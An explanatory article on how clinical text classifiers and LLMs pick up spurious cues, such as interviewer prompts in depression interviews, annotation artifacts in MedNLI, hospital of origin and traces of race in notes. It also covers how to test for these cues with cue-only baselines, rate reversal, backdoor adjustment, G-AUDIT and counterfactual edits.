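In one interview, Ellie asks whether the participant has ever been diagnosed with depression, and the participant describes a diagnosis from childhood. Ellie then asks how long ago it was, whether the participant still goes to therapy, and why they stopped. The GCN relied on just four of Ellie's questions in the whole interview, and the diagnosis question was not one of them. That makes sense, because Ellie can ask anyone about a diagnosis but asks the follow-up questions mainly after a yes.

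### What 35 people can show

The evaluation set contains 12 depressed people and 23 others, so one depressed person moves recall by 8 percentage points. The GCN's scores of 0.85, 0.88 and 0.90 correspond to five, four and three mistakes. The participant model and the Ellie model each correctly identified 11 of the 12 depressed people. The participant model had four false alarms and the Ellie model had three, so their scores differ by one person. A recall of 11 out of 12 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 65% to 99%. The Longformer results differ by more, but still by only four people (nine mistakes against five).

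The scores are probably also too high, because Burdisso and colleagues tried 100 combinations of settings for each model and apparently chose the best using the same 35 people they reported scores on. Those people are the DAIC-WOZ development set, which is meant for adjusting a model. Researchers began comparing models on it because a competition that used DAIC-WOZ had withheld the test labels.

In *Can Conversational Temporal Dynamics Improve Depression Detection in Dyads?*, Kang, Chou and colleagues (2026) excluded ten problematic sessions, which left 33 people in the development set. Their RoBERTa-based model had a macro-F1 of 0.69 on that set, with a 95% interval from 0.52 to 0.83. Their best system fell from 0.80 on the development set to 0.67 on the test set. They also cite a review of DAIC-WOZ research by Danylenko and Unold (2026), *Common Pitfalls and Recommendations for Use of Machine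 Learning*, which found that only a minority of studies report a test score.

The 2024 experiment is good evidence that Ellie's words alone predict depression much better than guessing, though it does not establish that they predict it better than the participants' words do. A cue-only baseline is meant to test only the first claim. The GCN made 4 mistakes using Ellie's words, whereas calling everyone healthy makes 12. Zhang and Poellabauer (2025), in *Mitigating Interviewer Bias in Multimodal Depression Detection*, provide stronger evidence for the first claim because they used all 189 interviews. They divided the interviews into five parts and tested on each part in turn, after training on the rest. An interviewer-only GCN had an F1 of 0.84 and an AUC of 0.89.

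### Two more collections

Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues repeated the comparison on two more collections, E-DAIC and ANDROIDS. E-DAIC extends DAIC-WOZ with interviews in which software controls Ellie. ANDROIDS contains interviews with 116 Italian speakers, 64 of whom had a clinician's diagnosis of depression. Its interviewers had instructions to ask as little as possible.

| Macro-F1 | Longformer, interviewer's words | Longformer, participant's words | GCN, interviewer's words | GCN, participant's words |
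|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANDROIDS (five-part test) | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| DAIC-WOZ development set | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| E-DAIC development set | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.70 |

The Italian result is the hardest to explain, because the GCN concentrated on prompts about the participant's family, work and past week, which do not obviously depend on an earlier answer. The interviewers may have known which participants were patients and spoken to them differently.

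The transcripts are another possible cause. ANDROIDS has none, and E-DAIC has them only for the participants, so Watawana and colleagues extracted the audio between the participants' turns and ran speech recognition on it. In one E-DAIC excerpt, Ellie's side contains the phrase "Thanks for watching!", which she is unlikely to have said and which the software probably produced from near-silence. If such errors are common, the text attributed to the interviewer may partly reflect how long participants paused.

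Zhang and Poellabauer got a very different result on ANDROIDS. Their interviewer-only GCN had an F1 of 0.59 and an AUC of 0.64, not far above chance. They also used automatic transcripts and a five-part test, so it is unclear why the two groups' results differ. Until someone explains the gap, the 0.98 is weak evidence about how interviewers in general affect a model.

Results on the test sets are mixed. On the 47 test interviews of DAIC-WOZ, the Longformer scored 0.53 with Ellie's words and 0.68 with the participants'. It found 3 of the 14 depressed people from Ellie's words and 7 from the participants', with five false alarms each time. I would not read much into a difference of four people. The GCN still did slightly better with Ellie's words, 0.62 against 0.59. Watawana and colleagues suggest that a model sensitive to context may be less prone to the shortcut. But on E-DAIC's test set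 the Longformer again did better with the interviewer's words, 0.56 against 0.40. Its results also seem unstable, since the interviewer-only Longformer scored 0.84 on the DAIC-WOZ development set in 2024 and 0.73 in 2026.

E-DAIC is not an independent replication either, because it evidently includes the DAIC-WOZ interviews. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (Lin, 2026) identifies 86 of E-DAIC's 275 interviews as new sessions with the automated Ellie. The other 189 match the number of interviews in DAIC-WOZ.

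Lin also tested 11 open LLMs that were instructed to fill in the PHQ-8 but not trained on these interviews. Their median AUC was 0.59 with only Ellie's words and 0.75 across the 880 configurations that included the participant's words. This suggests that most of the shortcut comes from training on the labels. An LLM can infer that a question about therapy is a clue, but without that training it has no information about how closely the question correlates with the label in this dataset. The models had at most 21 billion parameters and answered without writing out any reasoning, so larger ones might infer more.

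### A cue or second-hand evidence?

Unlike a hospital's letterhead, Ellie's follow-up questions depend on what the participant said, and a past diagnosis is relevant to whether someone is depressed now. So it's reasonable to object that a model using these questions is using real evidence, only second-hand.

Information theory makes the objection more precise. Let $Y$ be whether the person is depressed, $P$ the participant's words and $E$ Ellie's words. If the operator chose each prompt purely from what the participant had said, then

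$$I(Y;E) \le I(Y;P)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Ellie's words would then contain no information about depression beyond what was already in the participant's. If an interviewer-only model really does better, there are two likely reasons. The follow-up may condense a rambling answer into one fixed phrase that is easier to learn. Or the operator may have reacted to something missing from the transcript, such as the participant's voice, in which case the model is borrowing a person's judgement.

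Neither reason makes the cue safe to rely on. The connection between follow-up and depression depends on how this interviewer behaves, and it would disappear in a clinic that asks every patient about therapy. Zhang and Poellabauer's results on a Chinese collection are consistent with this. The 162 students each answered three questions picked at random from a large pool, and the interviewer-only model's AUC was 0.60.

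Screening is mainly useful for finding people whose depression nobody has noticed. A model that responds to "Do you still go to therapy?" finds people who have just told the interviewer about their treatment, because interviewers don't ask that question of someone who has never sought help. I think the question should therefore count as a spurious cue for screening, even though it would be fair evidence for a researcher estimating how many people in a group are depressed. A developer can test whether a model finds unnoticed depression by scoring it only on participants who report no earlier diagnosis.

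Deleting the interviewer's turns removes useful context, since "yes" means little without its question. When Zhang and Poellabauer removed the questions from a model that also used the participants' speech and text, its F1 on DAIC-WOZ fell from 0.82 to 0.70. The drop may come partly from losing context and partly from losing a shortcut, but the experiment cannot show how much each contributed.

Deleting the questions also leaves traces of them. A participant who answers "no i haven't gone to therapy" reveals the question. Kang and colleagues kept Ellie's words out of their models because of the known shortcut, but one of their models used the timing of both speakers' turns and had a macro-F1 of 0.75 on the development set and 0.63 on the test set. They acknowledge that the length of Ellie's turns may partly reflect which prompts the operator picked.

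### Medical statements without the patient's note

In MedNLI, a dataset for testing medical inference, the cue comes from the doctors who wrote the examples, rather than from someone reacting to the participant, as in the interviews. Each example pairs a sentence from an intensive-care patient's medical history with a short statement. The model must decide whether the statement is definitely true of the patient, possibly true or definitely false. Doctors wrote one statement of each kind for every sentence, so guessing is right a third of the time, and nobody should be able to do better without seeing the sentence from the patient's history.

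In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) had already found that a simple classifier could label many examples in general-purpose datasets of this kind from the statement alone, which they attributed to habits of the crowd workers who wrote the statements. Romanov and Shivade (2018), who introduced MedNLI in *Lessons from Natural Language Inference in the Clinical Domain*, ran the same kind of classifier on it. The F1 was 61.9, compared with 67.0 on SNLI, a large collection based on photo captions, so medical expertise had evidently not prevented the problem.

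Herlihy and Rudinger (2021), in *MedNLI Is Not Immune*, set out to find the cues. Their statement-only classifier was right on 62.6% of the test examples. It did best on false statements, recognising 73% of them, and worst on true ones, at 54%. They then measured which terms occurred disproportionately often with each label, and compared the statements with the original sentences to see how the doctors had written them. Three habits stood out:

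- For a true statement, doctors often replaced a specific term with a general one, such as "antibiotic" for clindamycin. Of the pairs that fit this pattern, 45% were true statements.
- For a possibly true statement, they often supplied a plausible cause, such as a drug overdose for a patient with an altered mental state. Of these pairs, 58% were possibly true.
- For a false statement, they often wrote that all was well, as in "normal breathing" or "no history of falls". Of these pairs, 84% were false.

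The last habit works so well because the patients were in intensive care, where little is normal. It would be hard to remove by deleting a few words, because each of the 15 terms most typical of false statements appears in less than half a percent of those statements. Many of the terms also contain "no" or "normal", and a classifier can probably use those words in phrases that were not in its training data.

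A cue-only model can beat a full-input model just because the full-input model's architecture is too weak to use the evidence, so the comparison should use the strongest full-input model available. When Herlihy and Rudinger gave their simple classifier the patient's sentence as well, its score fell from 0.63 to 0.51, even though that sentence contains relevant information. This type of classifier essentially averages the words and cannot capture how two sentences relate.

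A cue-only model can also help build a harder test. Herlihy and Rudinger repeatedly trained 64 simple classifiers on random portions of the data and set aside the examples that the classifiers usually got right. On the remaining test examples, a model given only the statement scored 0.40, compared with 0.37 for always choosing the most common label. Some of the drop in score is expected, because the filter removed examples that such classifiers usually label correctly. The harder set is more useful for testing other models, because success on it is less likely to come from cues in the statement alone.

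Having an LLM write the examples does not avoid the problem. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) describes statement-only models trained on SNLI, for which crowd workers wrote the statements. One such BERT model was right on 72% of SNLI's own evaluation examples and on 88% of those that GPT-4 wrote. GPT-4's statements seem to contain the same cues as the crowd workers', in a stronger form.

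### Available does not mean used

A high score from a model trained only on the cue shows that a shortcut is available, but a model given the whole input may not use it. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) edited the context in 600 examples to change the correct answer, leaving the part with the cue unchanged. A RoBERTa model given the full input usually changed its answer to match. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) covered more tasks and found that some full-input models rely on the shortcut, depending on the task and the data.

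There is some evidence that full-input models for depression interviews use question type. Zhang and Poellabauer trained one version of their model to recognise the type of each question as well as depression, and another to discard information about question type. On DAIC-WOZ, the first had an F1 of 0.89 and the second 0.82. On ANDROIDS, the first did no better (0.70, against 0.73 for the second). Question type thus seems to help on DAIC-WOZ in particular, though the study compared two training methods and did not test a single finished model.

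New models for DAIC-WOZ still take in both sides of the conversation. *Psychologically-Grounded Graph Modeling for Interpretable Depression Detection* (Vyalla, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges the problem with Ellie's prompts and reports a macro-F1 of 0.90 from sessions that include them. Burdisso and colleagues reached the same figure by exploiting the prompts on purpose. To interpret the newer score, readers would need to know how the same model performs when trained on Ellie's words alone.

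A low cue-only score also doesn't rule out spurious cues, as Srikanth and Rudinger point out, citing earlier work. Some cues appear only when two parts of the text are combined. A MedNLI model could label a statement true whenever it repeats words from the patient's history, and a cue-only baseline would miss this completely because neither part shows the overlap by itself.

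## Testing whether the model has learned the hospital instead of the patient

Training a model on notes from several hospitals can create a new shortcut, even though it should make the model more widely useful. Suppose one hospital contributes mostly positive cases and puts a distinctive heading on its notes. The heading then predicts the diagnosis across the pooled notes, but it doesn't help identify which of that hospital's patients are ill. Ding, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification*, call this *confounding by provenance*. The hospital is a confounder because it affects both the wording of the notes and the share of positive labels.

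A developer can test for spurious cues in depression interviews by training a model on the interviewer's words alone. A hospital's abbreviations and phrasing run through the whole note, so the developer needs a different test.

### Two hospitals in one collection

The Social History Annotation Corpus combines 2,528 passages from the University of Washington's medical center with 1,877 from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records from a Boston hospital. The Washington patients had chronic pain. Four medical students marked what each passage recorded about alcohol, drugs, tobacco, employment and living situation. Ding and colleagues used the drug annotations to label each passage positive for drug abuse if it records current or past use, and negative otherwise.

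The label is positive for 41.1% of the Washington passages and 19.8% of the MIMIC ones. Ding and colleagues attribute the gap to how the passages were sampled, and think it is probably weak evidence about drug use at the two hospitals. The corpus's creators chose 71% of the training passages by active learning, in which a program picks the examples for people to label. They used it to find more passages that recorded substance use, unemployment or homelessness.

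A rule that ranks every Washington passage above every MIMIC passage, without reading any of them, has an AUC of 0.62 on these figures. A model can apply the same rule if it can tell the hospitals apart. Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, a software package for testing such models, break the shortcut into two steps:

$$P(y\mid t)=\sum_z P(y\mid z)\,P(z\mid t)$$

Here $t$ is a part of the text unrelated to drugs, such as a heading, $z$ is the hospital and $y$ is the label. If the heading makes it 95% certain that a passage comes from Washington, the estimated probability of drug abuse is 0.95 × 0.411 + 0.05 × 0.198, or about 0.40. This shortcut can fail even at a hospital that supplied the training data. If Washington starts to send the model every patient's notes instead of a selected sample, the hospital's positive rate will probably fall, which would make the estimate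 too high even if the heading still identifies the hospital correctly.

### Reversing the hospitals' positive rates

Ding and colleagues' test changes how often each hospital's notes are positive and leaves the notes themselves alone. It describes the difference between the hospitals by a ratio:

$$\alpha=\frac{P(y=1\mid z=\text{MIMIC})}{P(y=1\mid z=\text{Washington})}$$

They drew 2,000 training passages so that 20% of the MIMIC passages and 50% of the Washington passages were positive, which makes $\alpha_{\text{train}}$ 0.4. They then drew test sets of 500 passages with values of $\alpha_{\text{test}}$ from 0 to 10. In each experiment, they kept the share of passages from each hospital and the overall share of positives the same in training and testing. They also varied the mixture of hospitals, which gave 1,287 workable combinations, and repeated each one five times.

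For example, suppose each test set has 250 passages from each hospital. When $\alpha_{\text{test}}$ is 0.4, as in training, 125 of the Washington passages and 50 of the MIMIC passages are positive. When it is 2.5, the numbers are swapped. Both test sets have 175 positives, so a model that relies only on what the passages record about drugs should do about equally well on both if the two hospitals' passages are equally easy to classify.

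The performance measure is the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). The curve shows how precision changes as the model flags more passages and its recall rises. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random ranking scores about the overall share of positives, here 0.35. This baseline changes with the share of positives, which is one reason to hold that share constant.

The result is a graph of AUPRC against $\alpha_{\text{test}}$. A flat line means the model is robust to the change, and the line's height shows how well the model performs. If the line falls as $\alpha_{\text{test}}$ rises above 0.4, the model has probably relied on the hospital. Below 0.4, positives are even more concentrated in Washington than in training, so the shortcut works better and the score can rise.

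Ding and colleagues used logistic regression, a simple classifier that adds up weighted features, with two different sets of features. The first set recorded whether each word was present. The second consisted of 384 numbers from Sentence-BERT, a model that represents texts with similar meanings by similar numbers. With word features, AUPRC ranged from 0.87 to 0.95 and fell as a larger share of the positives came from MIMIC.

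A falling line could also mean that drug use is harder to recognise in MIMIC passages. Reversing the pattern in training can check this. In a follow-up, *Enhancing Robustness of Foundation Model Representations under Provenance-related Distribution Shifts*, Ding, Sheng and colleagues (2023) reversed it and got roughly a mirror image of the original graph, which a difference in difficulty alone would not produce.

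### Averaging over the hospitals

The first study also tested a repair called *backdoor adjustment*, which Landeiro and Culotta had adapted from causal inference for classifying text:

$$P(y\mid x)=\sum_z P(y\mid x,z)\,P(z)$$

Here $x$ is the text, and $P(y\mid x,z)$ is the model's probability of label $y$ if that text came from hospital $z$. $P(z)$ is the share of training passages from hospital $z$, and the sum runs over all hospitals. Epidemiologists use the same kind of sum to compare death rates among people with and without kidney disease as if both groups had the same mix of ages.

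During training, the model receives the hospital as an extra input. It can use that input to account for the difference in positive rates between hospitals, which should reduce the weight it puts on headings and abbreviations. When the model is used, it doesn't receive the hospital, so it calculates the probability once for each hospital and averages the results.

Logistic regression calculates the log-odds of a positive label, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, by adding contributions from the text and the hospital. Take an invented passage whose words contribute −1, including the model's constant term. Suppose that Washington adds 1 and MIMIC subtracts 0.5. The log-odds are then 0 for Washington and −1.5 for MIMIC, which correspond to probabilities of 0.50 and 0.18. If 60% of the training passages came from Washington, the adjusted probability is

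$$0.6\times0.50+0.4\times0.18\approx0.37$$

The result is 0.37 whichever hospital the passage came from. A model that recognised Washington's style and used the higher positive rate there might have given 0.50.

Ding and colleagues set the hospital input to 10 instead of 1. As in Puli and colleagues' experiment, training favours features with large values, so the model should attribute the difference between hospitals to the hospital input rather than the words.

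When positives were most concentrated in MIMIC, adjustment raised AUPRC by 0.04 to 0.06 with Sentence-BERT features and by 0.02 to 0.04 with word features. When Washington had an even larger share of the positives than in training, adjustment lowered AUPRC by 0.01 to 0.02. This loss is expected because adjustment removes a cue that still works there. Adjustment is still a fairly good trade if a developer does not know which way the rates will move, but the larger gains come from drastic changes. At a ratio of 10, for example, with equal numbers from each hospital, 64% of MIMIC passages and 6% of Washington passages would be positive.

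Adjustment leaves words that reveal the hospital in the text, and the model can still put some weight on them. Even after adjustment, the Sentence-BERT models lost more performance than the word models as the ratio rose.

### Larger and fine-tuned models

An LLM is trained on far more kinds of writing than any two hospitals produce, so it might depend less on one hospital's style. Ding and colleagues tested this in a follow-up, using numerical representations from Llama 2, an open LLM. They fitted a straight line to AUPRC against the logarithm of $\alpha_{\text{test}}$, so a slope of zero means the shift has no effect. When 72% of passages were positive, the size of the slope was 0.028 for Sentence-BERT, 0.013 for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 0.016 for plain word features. Llama 2 was thus barely more robust than a list of the words present. Adjustment made only a small difference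 to Llama 2, though in another setting it cut Sentence-BERT's slope from 0.035 to 0.005.

In both studies, the language model's weights stayed fixed. Tan and colleagues instead fine-tuned all of BERT and used a stronger association between source and label, with positive rates of about 20% in one source and 80% in the other. They then reversed the rates and measured *worst-group accuracy*, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of source and label. It was 0.83 for drug abuse in the Social History Annotation Corpus.

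On another task, predicting death in hospital from MIMIC notes, worst-group accuracy was only 0.37. The two "sources" were patients admitted through the emergency room and patients admitted by referral or for a normal delivery. But admission through the emergency room is real evidence about a patient's risk, so it is less clearly a spurious cue than a hospital's letterhead.

The ordinary test score poorly predicted these failures. Across five training runs, models with similar scores on the familiar pattern had quite different scores on the reversed one. The value of $\alpha_{\text{test}}$ was a much better predictor, and a straight line fitted to it explained 86% to 97% of the variation in worst-group accuracy, depending on the collection. Tan and colleagues suggest that developers measure this line before deployment and then track $\alpha$ in incoming notes. Tracking $\alpha$ would require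 labels for a sample of the new notes, because it depends on how many are positive at each hospital.

Backdoor adjustment lowered the fine-tuned model's worst-group accuracy on the drug task from 0.83 to 0.52, whereas evening out the two sources' positive rates before training raised it to 0.87. Tan and colleagues left backdoor adjustment out of their main comparison because its inventors had not designed it for models fine-tuned in this way. The 2023 gains are therefore a poor basis for predicting how adjustment would affect a fine-tuned LLM.

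### Traces of the patient's race

Notes can also reveal which group a patient belongs to, even without the obvious words. *Write It Like You See It* (Adam, Yang and colleagues, 2022) studied nursing notes for about 28,000 patients in MIMIC and 30,000 at Columbia University's medical center in New York, all of whom had described themselves as Black or White. The researchers deleted explicit terms for race and, at Columbia, names of neighbourhoods and hospitals that could stand in for it. Models still distinguished Black from White patients with an AUC of 0.83 on MIMIC and 0.78 at Columbia.

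Some of the evidence of a patient's race was medical, such as sickle cell disease, which is more common in Black patients. Other evidence reflected what nurses noticed or chose to write. Words for redness, bruising and paleness predicted that a patient was White, although nurses should record these signs for everyone. In MIMIC, notes mentioned a husband for 64% of married White women and 50% of married Black women. When the researchers removed the 25 most predictive words for each race, the AUC for predicting race was still 0.73, so removing more words is unlikely to solve the problem.

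Adam and colleagues also showed ten of the redacted notes to 42 physicians, who guessed the patient's race correctly 54% of the time. The physicians said that about three quarters of their answers were complete guesses. Adam and colleagues conclude that people reviewing a model might not notice that it was using race. The comparison with the models is weaker than it looks, because the researchers chose four notes that a model had classified correctly, four that it had classified incorrectly and two for which its prediction was uncertain. That model would have scored about 50% on these ten notes. The most accurate models also used all of a patient's notes together, an average of 24 per patient in MIMIC, whereas the physicians judged each patient from one note.

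To test whether these traces could affect care, the researchers ran a simulation with real notes from 2,014 Black and 2,014 White adults. They randomly assigned half the patients a condition that called for treatment, then simulated biased treatment decisions. In one version, 80% of eligible White patients received treatment but only 70% of eligible Black patients did. The researchers trained a classifier on these decisions, using the redacted notes and whether each patient had the condition as inputs. It recommended treatment less often for Black patients, by about 3 percentage points when the gap in the training data was 10 points and by nearly 10 points when the gap was 30.

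Because the researchers assigned the condition at random, the notes contained no medical reason for the difference. The classifier must have reproduced part of the bias through traces of race. The simulation does not show how large the effect would be for real treatment decisions, which also depend on what the notes say about the patient's illness.

### Ranking the properties of a dataset by risk

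A hospital may record dozens of properties for each note, including the department, the year and the patient's age, and testing a model against every one would take a long time. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) presents G-AUDIT, a method for choosing which properties to test. It gives each property $A$ two scores.

*Utility* is the mutual information between the property and the label $Y$:

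$$MI(A;Y)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid A)$$

Here $H$ is the uncertainty about the label, before and after the property is known. In the Social History Annotation Corpus, uncertainty about drug abuse is 0.90 bits, and knowing the hospital reduces it by about 0.04 bits. This small reduction corresponds to one hospital having twice the positive rate of the other. G-AUDIT also corrects the score for agreement expected by chance.

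*Detectability* measures how well a model can predict the property from the text. The auditor trains a model to predict the property, obtains a prediction $\hat A$ for each note from a version not trained on that note, and calculates $MI(A;\hat A)$. A property is a serious shortcut risk only if both scores are high. For example, a model cannot use the hospital as a shortcut if it cannot identify the hospital from the text, or if every hospital has the same positive rate.

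When the patient's condition determines what the note says, a model might guess that a note came from Washington because it mentions heroin. The hospital would then look detectable even if the two hospitals wrote in the same style. G-AUDIT therefore trains separate predictors on positive and negative notes. If the label instead depends on the text, as when annotators judge a phrase, splitting the notes by label could create a false association, so the auditor trains a single predictor.

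Drenkow and colleagues applied the method to 5,201 excerpts from medical records at Johns Hopkins. The model had to decide whether a phrase was stigmatising. For example, "the patient claims to brush their teeth" casts doubt on the patient, while "insurance claims" does not. Three tasks covered phrases about credibility, compliance with treatment, and appearance or demeanour. For compliance and appearance, the clinical specialty had higher utility than the patient's race or sex. For credibility, all three properties had low utility, although sex was easier to detect there than any property in the other two tasks.

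So an audit limited to race and sex would have missed the larger risk. But a model that relied on specialty could still treat patients differently by race and sex, since all the obstetrics and gynaecology patients were female and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black.

The two scores do not measure how much harm a shortcut could do, so G-AUDIT includes an optional experiment. The auditor inserts an artificial token into the texts, makes it agree with the label to a chosen degree, trains a model, and tests it with the token's link to the label reversed. The drop in AUC is an approximate upper limit on the drop that a real property with the same utility could cause. For the riskiest properties in a collection of skin images, this limit was about 0.2.

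G-AUDIT examines the data, not a finished model, so a high-risk property is only a candidate for further testing. It can also rank only recorded properties, so if nobody noted which template a clinician used, the template will not appear in the ranking.

### Why one new hospital is a weak test

The usual way to check for this problem is external validation, or testing a finished model on notes from a hospital that supplied no training data. This was once rare. *Clinical Text Data in Machine Learning*, a 2020 review, reported that most studies used only notes from the researchers' own institution.

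Recent tests have found that LLMs perform worse on records from other hospitals, by varying amounts. *Comorbidity Classification from Clinical Free-Text using Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 24-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on records from a sleep clinic in Bern. Its macro-F1 was 0.92 on the clinic's records and 0.88 on American discharge summaries. Clinicians in Bern often list a stroke patient's other conditions together in a section on risk factors, and the model may have learned to rely on that layout.

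But a lower score at a new site does not prove that a model learned the first hospital's habits. In *Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals* (2026), a classifier that sorted patients' online questions into eight types fell from an F1 of 0.68 to 0.58 on a new platform. Qwen2.5-7B, an LLM that the researchers had only prompted, fell by twice as much, from about 0.59 to 0.39. It was not trained on the first platform's labels, so a shortcut learned from them cannot explain its drop. The new questions may have been harder to classify.

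Passing a test at a new hospital is just as hard to interpret as failing one, because the new hospital may share the cue. *Automating surgical procedure extraction for society of surgeons adult cardiac surgery registry* reports no significant loss in performance when a model moved from a main campus to other hospitals in the same health system. Those hospitals had a different mix of operations and some different surgeons, but shared templates or training could still have helped the model.

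A model's accuracy may also depend on something other than the hospital, such as the specialty of the clinician who wrote the note. *Generalization of finetuned transformer language models to new clinical contexts* tested a model that extracts information about seizures from notes. The model was trained on epilepsy specialists' notes from the University of Pennsylvania, and it extracted seizure frequency and the date of the last seizure about as well from specialists' notes at the University of Michigan. It was less accurate at judging whether patients were seizure-free when non-specialists had written the notes. Testing it only on the Michigan notes would not have revealed this.

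More notes from the same new hospital do not help much, because they represent only one hospital. If a model failed at 30% of hospitals, it would pass at a randomly chosen hospital 70% of the time. A developer would need to test the model at nine hospitals to have a 95% chance of finding at least one failure.

Some external tests cannot detect confounding by provenance. In one part of *The 2022 n2c2/UW Shared Task on Extracting Social Determinants of Health* (2023), teams trained models on MIMIC passages and tested them on passages from the University of Washington. This measures how well a model works on unfamiliar notes. But all the training passages came from one source, so the models could not have learned to rely on differences between hospitals.

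A model's AUC at one new hospital may not reveal that it has learned such a difference. If all the notes there share a template, the template shifts every patient's score by a similar amount, so the ranking of patients and the AUC stay almost the same. The number of patients above the threshold for a positive result can still change a great deal. With the weights in the invented example, changing the note style from MIMIC-like to Washington-like would raise the same patient's probability from 0.18 to 0.50. An external test should therefore report false alarms and missed cases separately for each hospital, at the threshold clinicians will use.

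## Editing one feature of a text to see whether the answer changes

Reversing the positive rates of two hospitals can show that a model relies on where notes come from, but it can't show which words the model responds to. A more specific test is the *counterfactual edit*, which changes one feature of a text and leaves the medical facts unchanged. Suppose a model reports drug use in a note that mentions wine with dinner and says nothing about drugs. If the model stops reporting drug use when the mention of wine is deleted, that mention affected the answer. The test doesn't require access to the training data or the model's weights, so a hospital can also use it on an LLM rented from another company.

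The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose one feature, such as mentions of alcohol or the patient's gender.
2. Edit that feature in each text and leave everything else alone.
3. Have someone with clinical knowledge check that the medical facts, and so the correct answer, are still the same.
4. Run the model on the unedited texts at least twice, to measure how often its answers change by themselves.
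5. Run the model on the edited texts and count the changes.

### Making an edit that changes only one thing

Swapping a patient's gender can also affect the name, the pronouns and sometimes the medical facts of the case. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of LLMs for emergency triage, swaps the gender and first name but leaves the complaint, vital signs, history, medications and allergies unchanged. It excludes pregnancy and complaints involving organs such as the ovaries or prostate, where a swap would make no clinical sense. As a control, it replaces the name with another of the same gender and race. If the control changes as many answers as the gender swap, gender is probably not responsible.

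Deletions are often harder. If an editor removes the mention of wine by cutting "Drinks wine but uses no other drugs" to "Uses no other drugs", the text still suggests that the patient uses some drug.

Automated checks can miss bad edits. In one test from *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a model had to make the smallest realistic change to a case that would make a different answer correct. It changed a 24-year-old man into a woman, which did not change the correct answer. An automated judge still gave the edit full marks for plausibility, because it assessed whether the new case was realistic, not whether the edit changed the correct answer. When a person reviewed 100 edits that an LLM had approved for Ravuru and Srivastava, 94 had kept the correct answer, as intended. Because the other six had not, even a perfect model would change its answer in about 6% of cases.

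Researchers can also add a phrase to the text. Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, added one line to children's emergency cases, for example that the family had no insurance or that the child had arrived by ambulance. Ten models, told to ignore such context, then assigned each case one of five urgency levels. Aljohani and colleagues caution that the resulting shifts differ in meaning. A recent hospital stay for the same complaint might have a bearing on how sick a child is, while insurance does not.

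### Counting the changes

The *flip rate* is the share of cases in which an edit changes the model's answer. If the correct answers are known, a tester can also compare accuracy before and after the edit. For example, a model might answer yes or no for 100 notes, before and after someone removes every mention of alcohol.

| | Right after the edit | Wrong after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Right before the edit | 74 | 11 |
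| Wrong before the edit | 3 | 12 |

The flip rate is 14%, and accuracy falls from 85% to 77%. *McNemar's test* estimates whether chance could explain such a fall. It ignores the 86 notes where the model was right both times or wrong both times. If the edit had no tendency to help or harm, each of the other 14 changes would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. With $b$ changes from right to wrong, $c$ from wrong to right, and $n=b+c$, the exact p-value is

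$$p = 2\sum_{k=0}^{\min(b,c)}\binom{n}{k}\Big/2^{n} = \frac{2\,(1+14+91+364)}{16{,}384}\approx 0.06$$

This just misses the usual threshold of 0.05, so 100 notes are barely enough to detect a fall of eight points. With 200 notes and the same proportions (22 changes against 6), p would be about 0.004. Many statistics packages also offer an approximate version of the test based on $(b-c)^2/(b+c)$. For the 100 notes, it gives p = 0.03, which is below the threshold, so the exact version is safer when there are few changes.

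McNemar's test only detects an imbalance between the number of answers that become wrong and the number that become right. If seven answers had changed in each direction, accuracy would be unchanged and p would be 1, even though the edit had changed the answer for 14 patients. A tester should therefore also report the flip rate, the share of all answers that change. When there are more than two possible answers, a model can also switch from one wrong answer to another, which raises the flip rate but doesn't affect McNemar's test.

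In triage, the direction of a change matters as much as how often changes occur. Aljohani and colleagues count shifts towards less urgent care separately from shifts towards more urgent care, because the first can delay treatment and the second mostly takes up time and beds. On average, adding a line changed the urgency level in 16.0% of cases for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open LLM, and in 5.3% after they fine-tuned it for triage. Larger models and medical models were not consistently more stable.

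### Answers that change without the edit

An LLM usually picks its words partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently on a second run. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, describe measurements of this by Bellibatlu and colleagues. Across six models, the share of decisions that changed between runs with an identical prompt ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. In one model, it was 2.2% for decisions about moving a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for decisions about caution with controlled drugs. If 14% of answers change after an edit, that could therefore be more than random variation would produce in one model but not in another.

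Any change of wording may also change an LLM's answer, so comparing the edited text with a rerun of the original isn't sufficient. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the LLM DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of them. When they paraphrased one sentence without changing its meaning, the model changed its answer in 14.1%. The difference was not statistically significant.

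They recommend comparing each edit with a paraphrase that changes a similar share of the text, because paraphrases that change more of the text also change the answer more often. For one triage question, paraphrasing changed 6% of answers when it altered 5% of the text, and 14% when it altered 60%. They also re-examined an earlier study of how gender and tone affect triage. Of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 showed a larger effect than rerunning the same prompt, but only two of those 14 also showed a larger effect than a matched paraphrase.

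The re-examination used only 100 cases, so it could easily have missed moderate effects. A paraphrase may also alter the meaning slightly, which would make the comparison too strict. Two edits with the same flip rate can also do different kinds of harm. If paraphrases push answers in both directions about equally, no group of patients loses out on average, whereas a gender swap could push most of the changed answers the same way. A model that changes 14% of its answers after a harmless rewording has a reliability problem, whether or not it is biased.

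Flip rates also don't capture changes in confidence that leave the answer the same, such as a fall in the probability of "yes" from 0.95 to 0.85. Comparing the probabilities directly is much more sensitive, but many commercial LLMs do not provide them.

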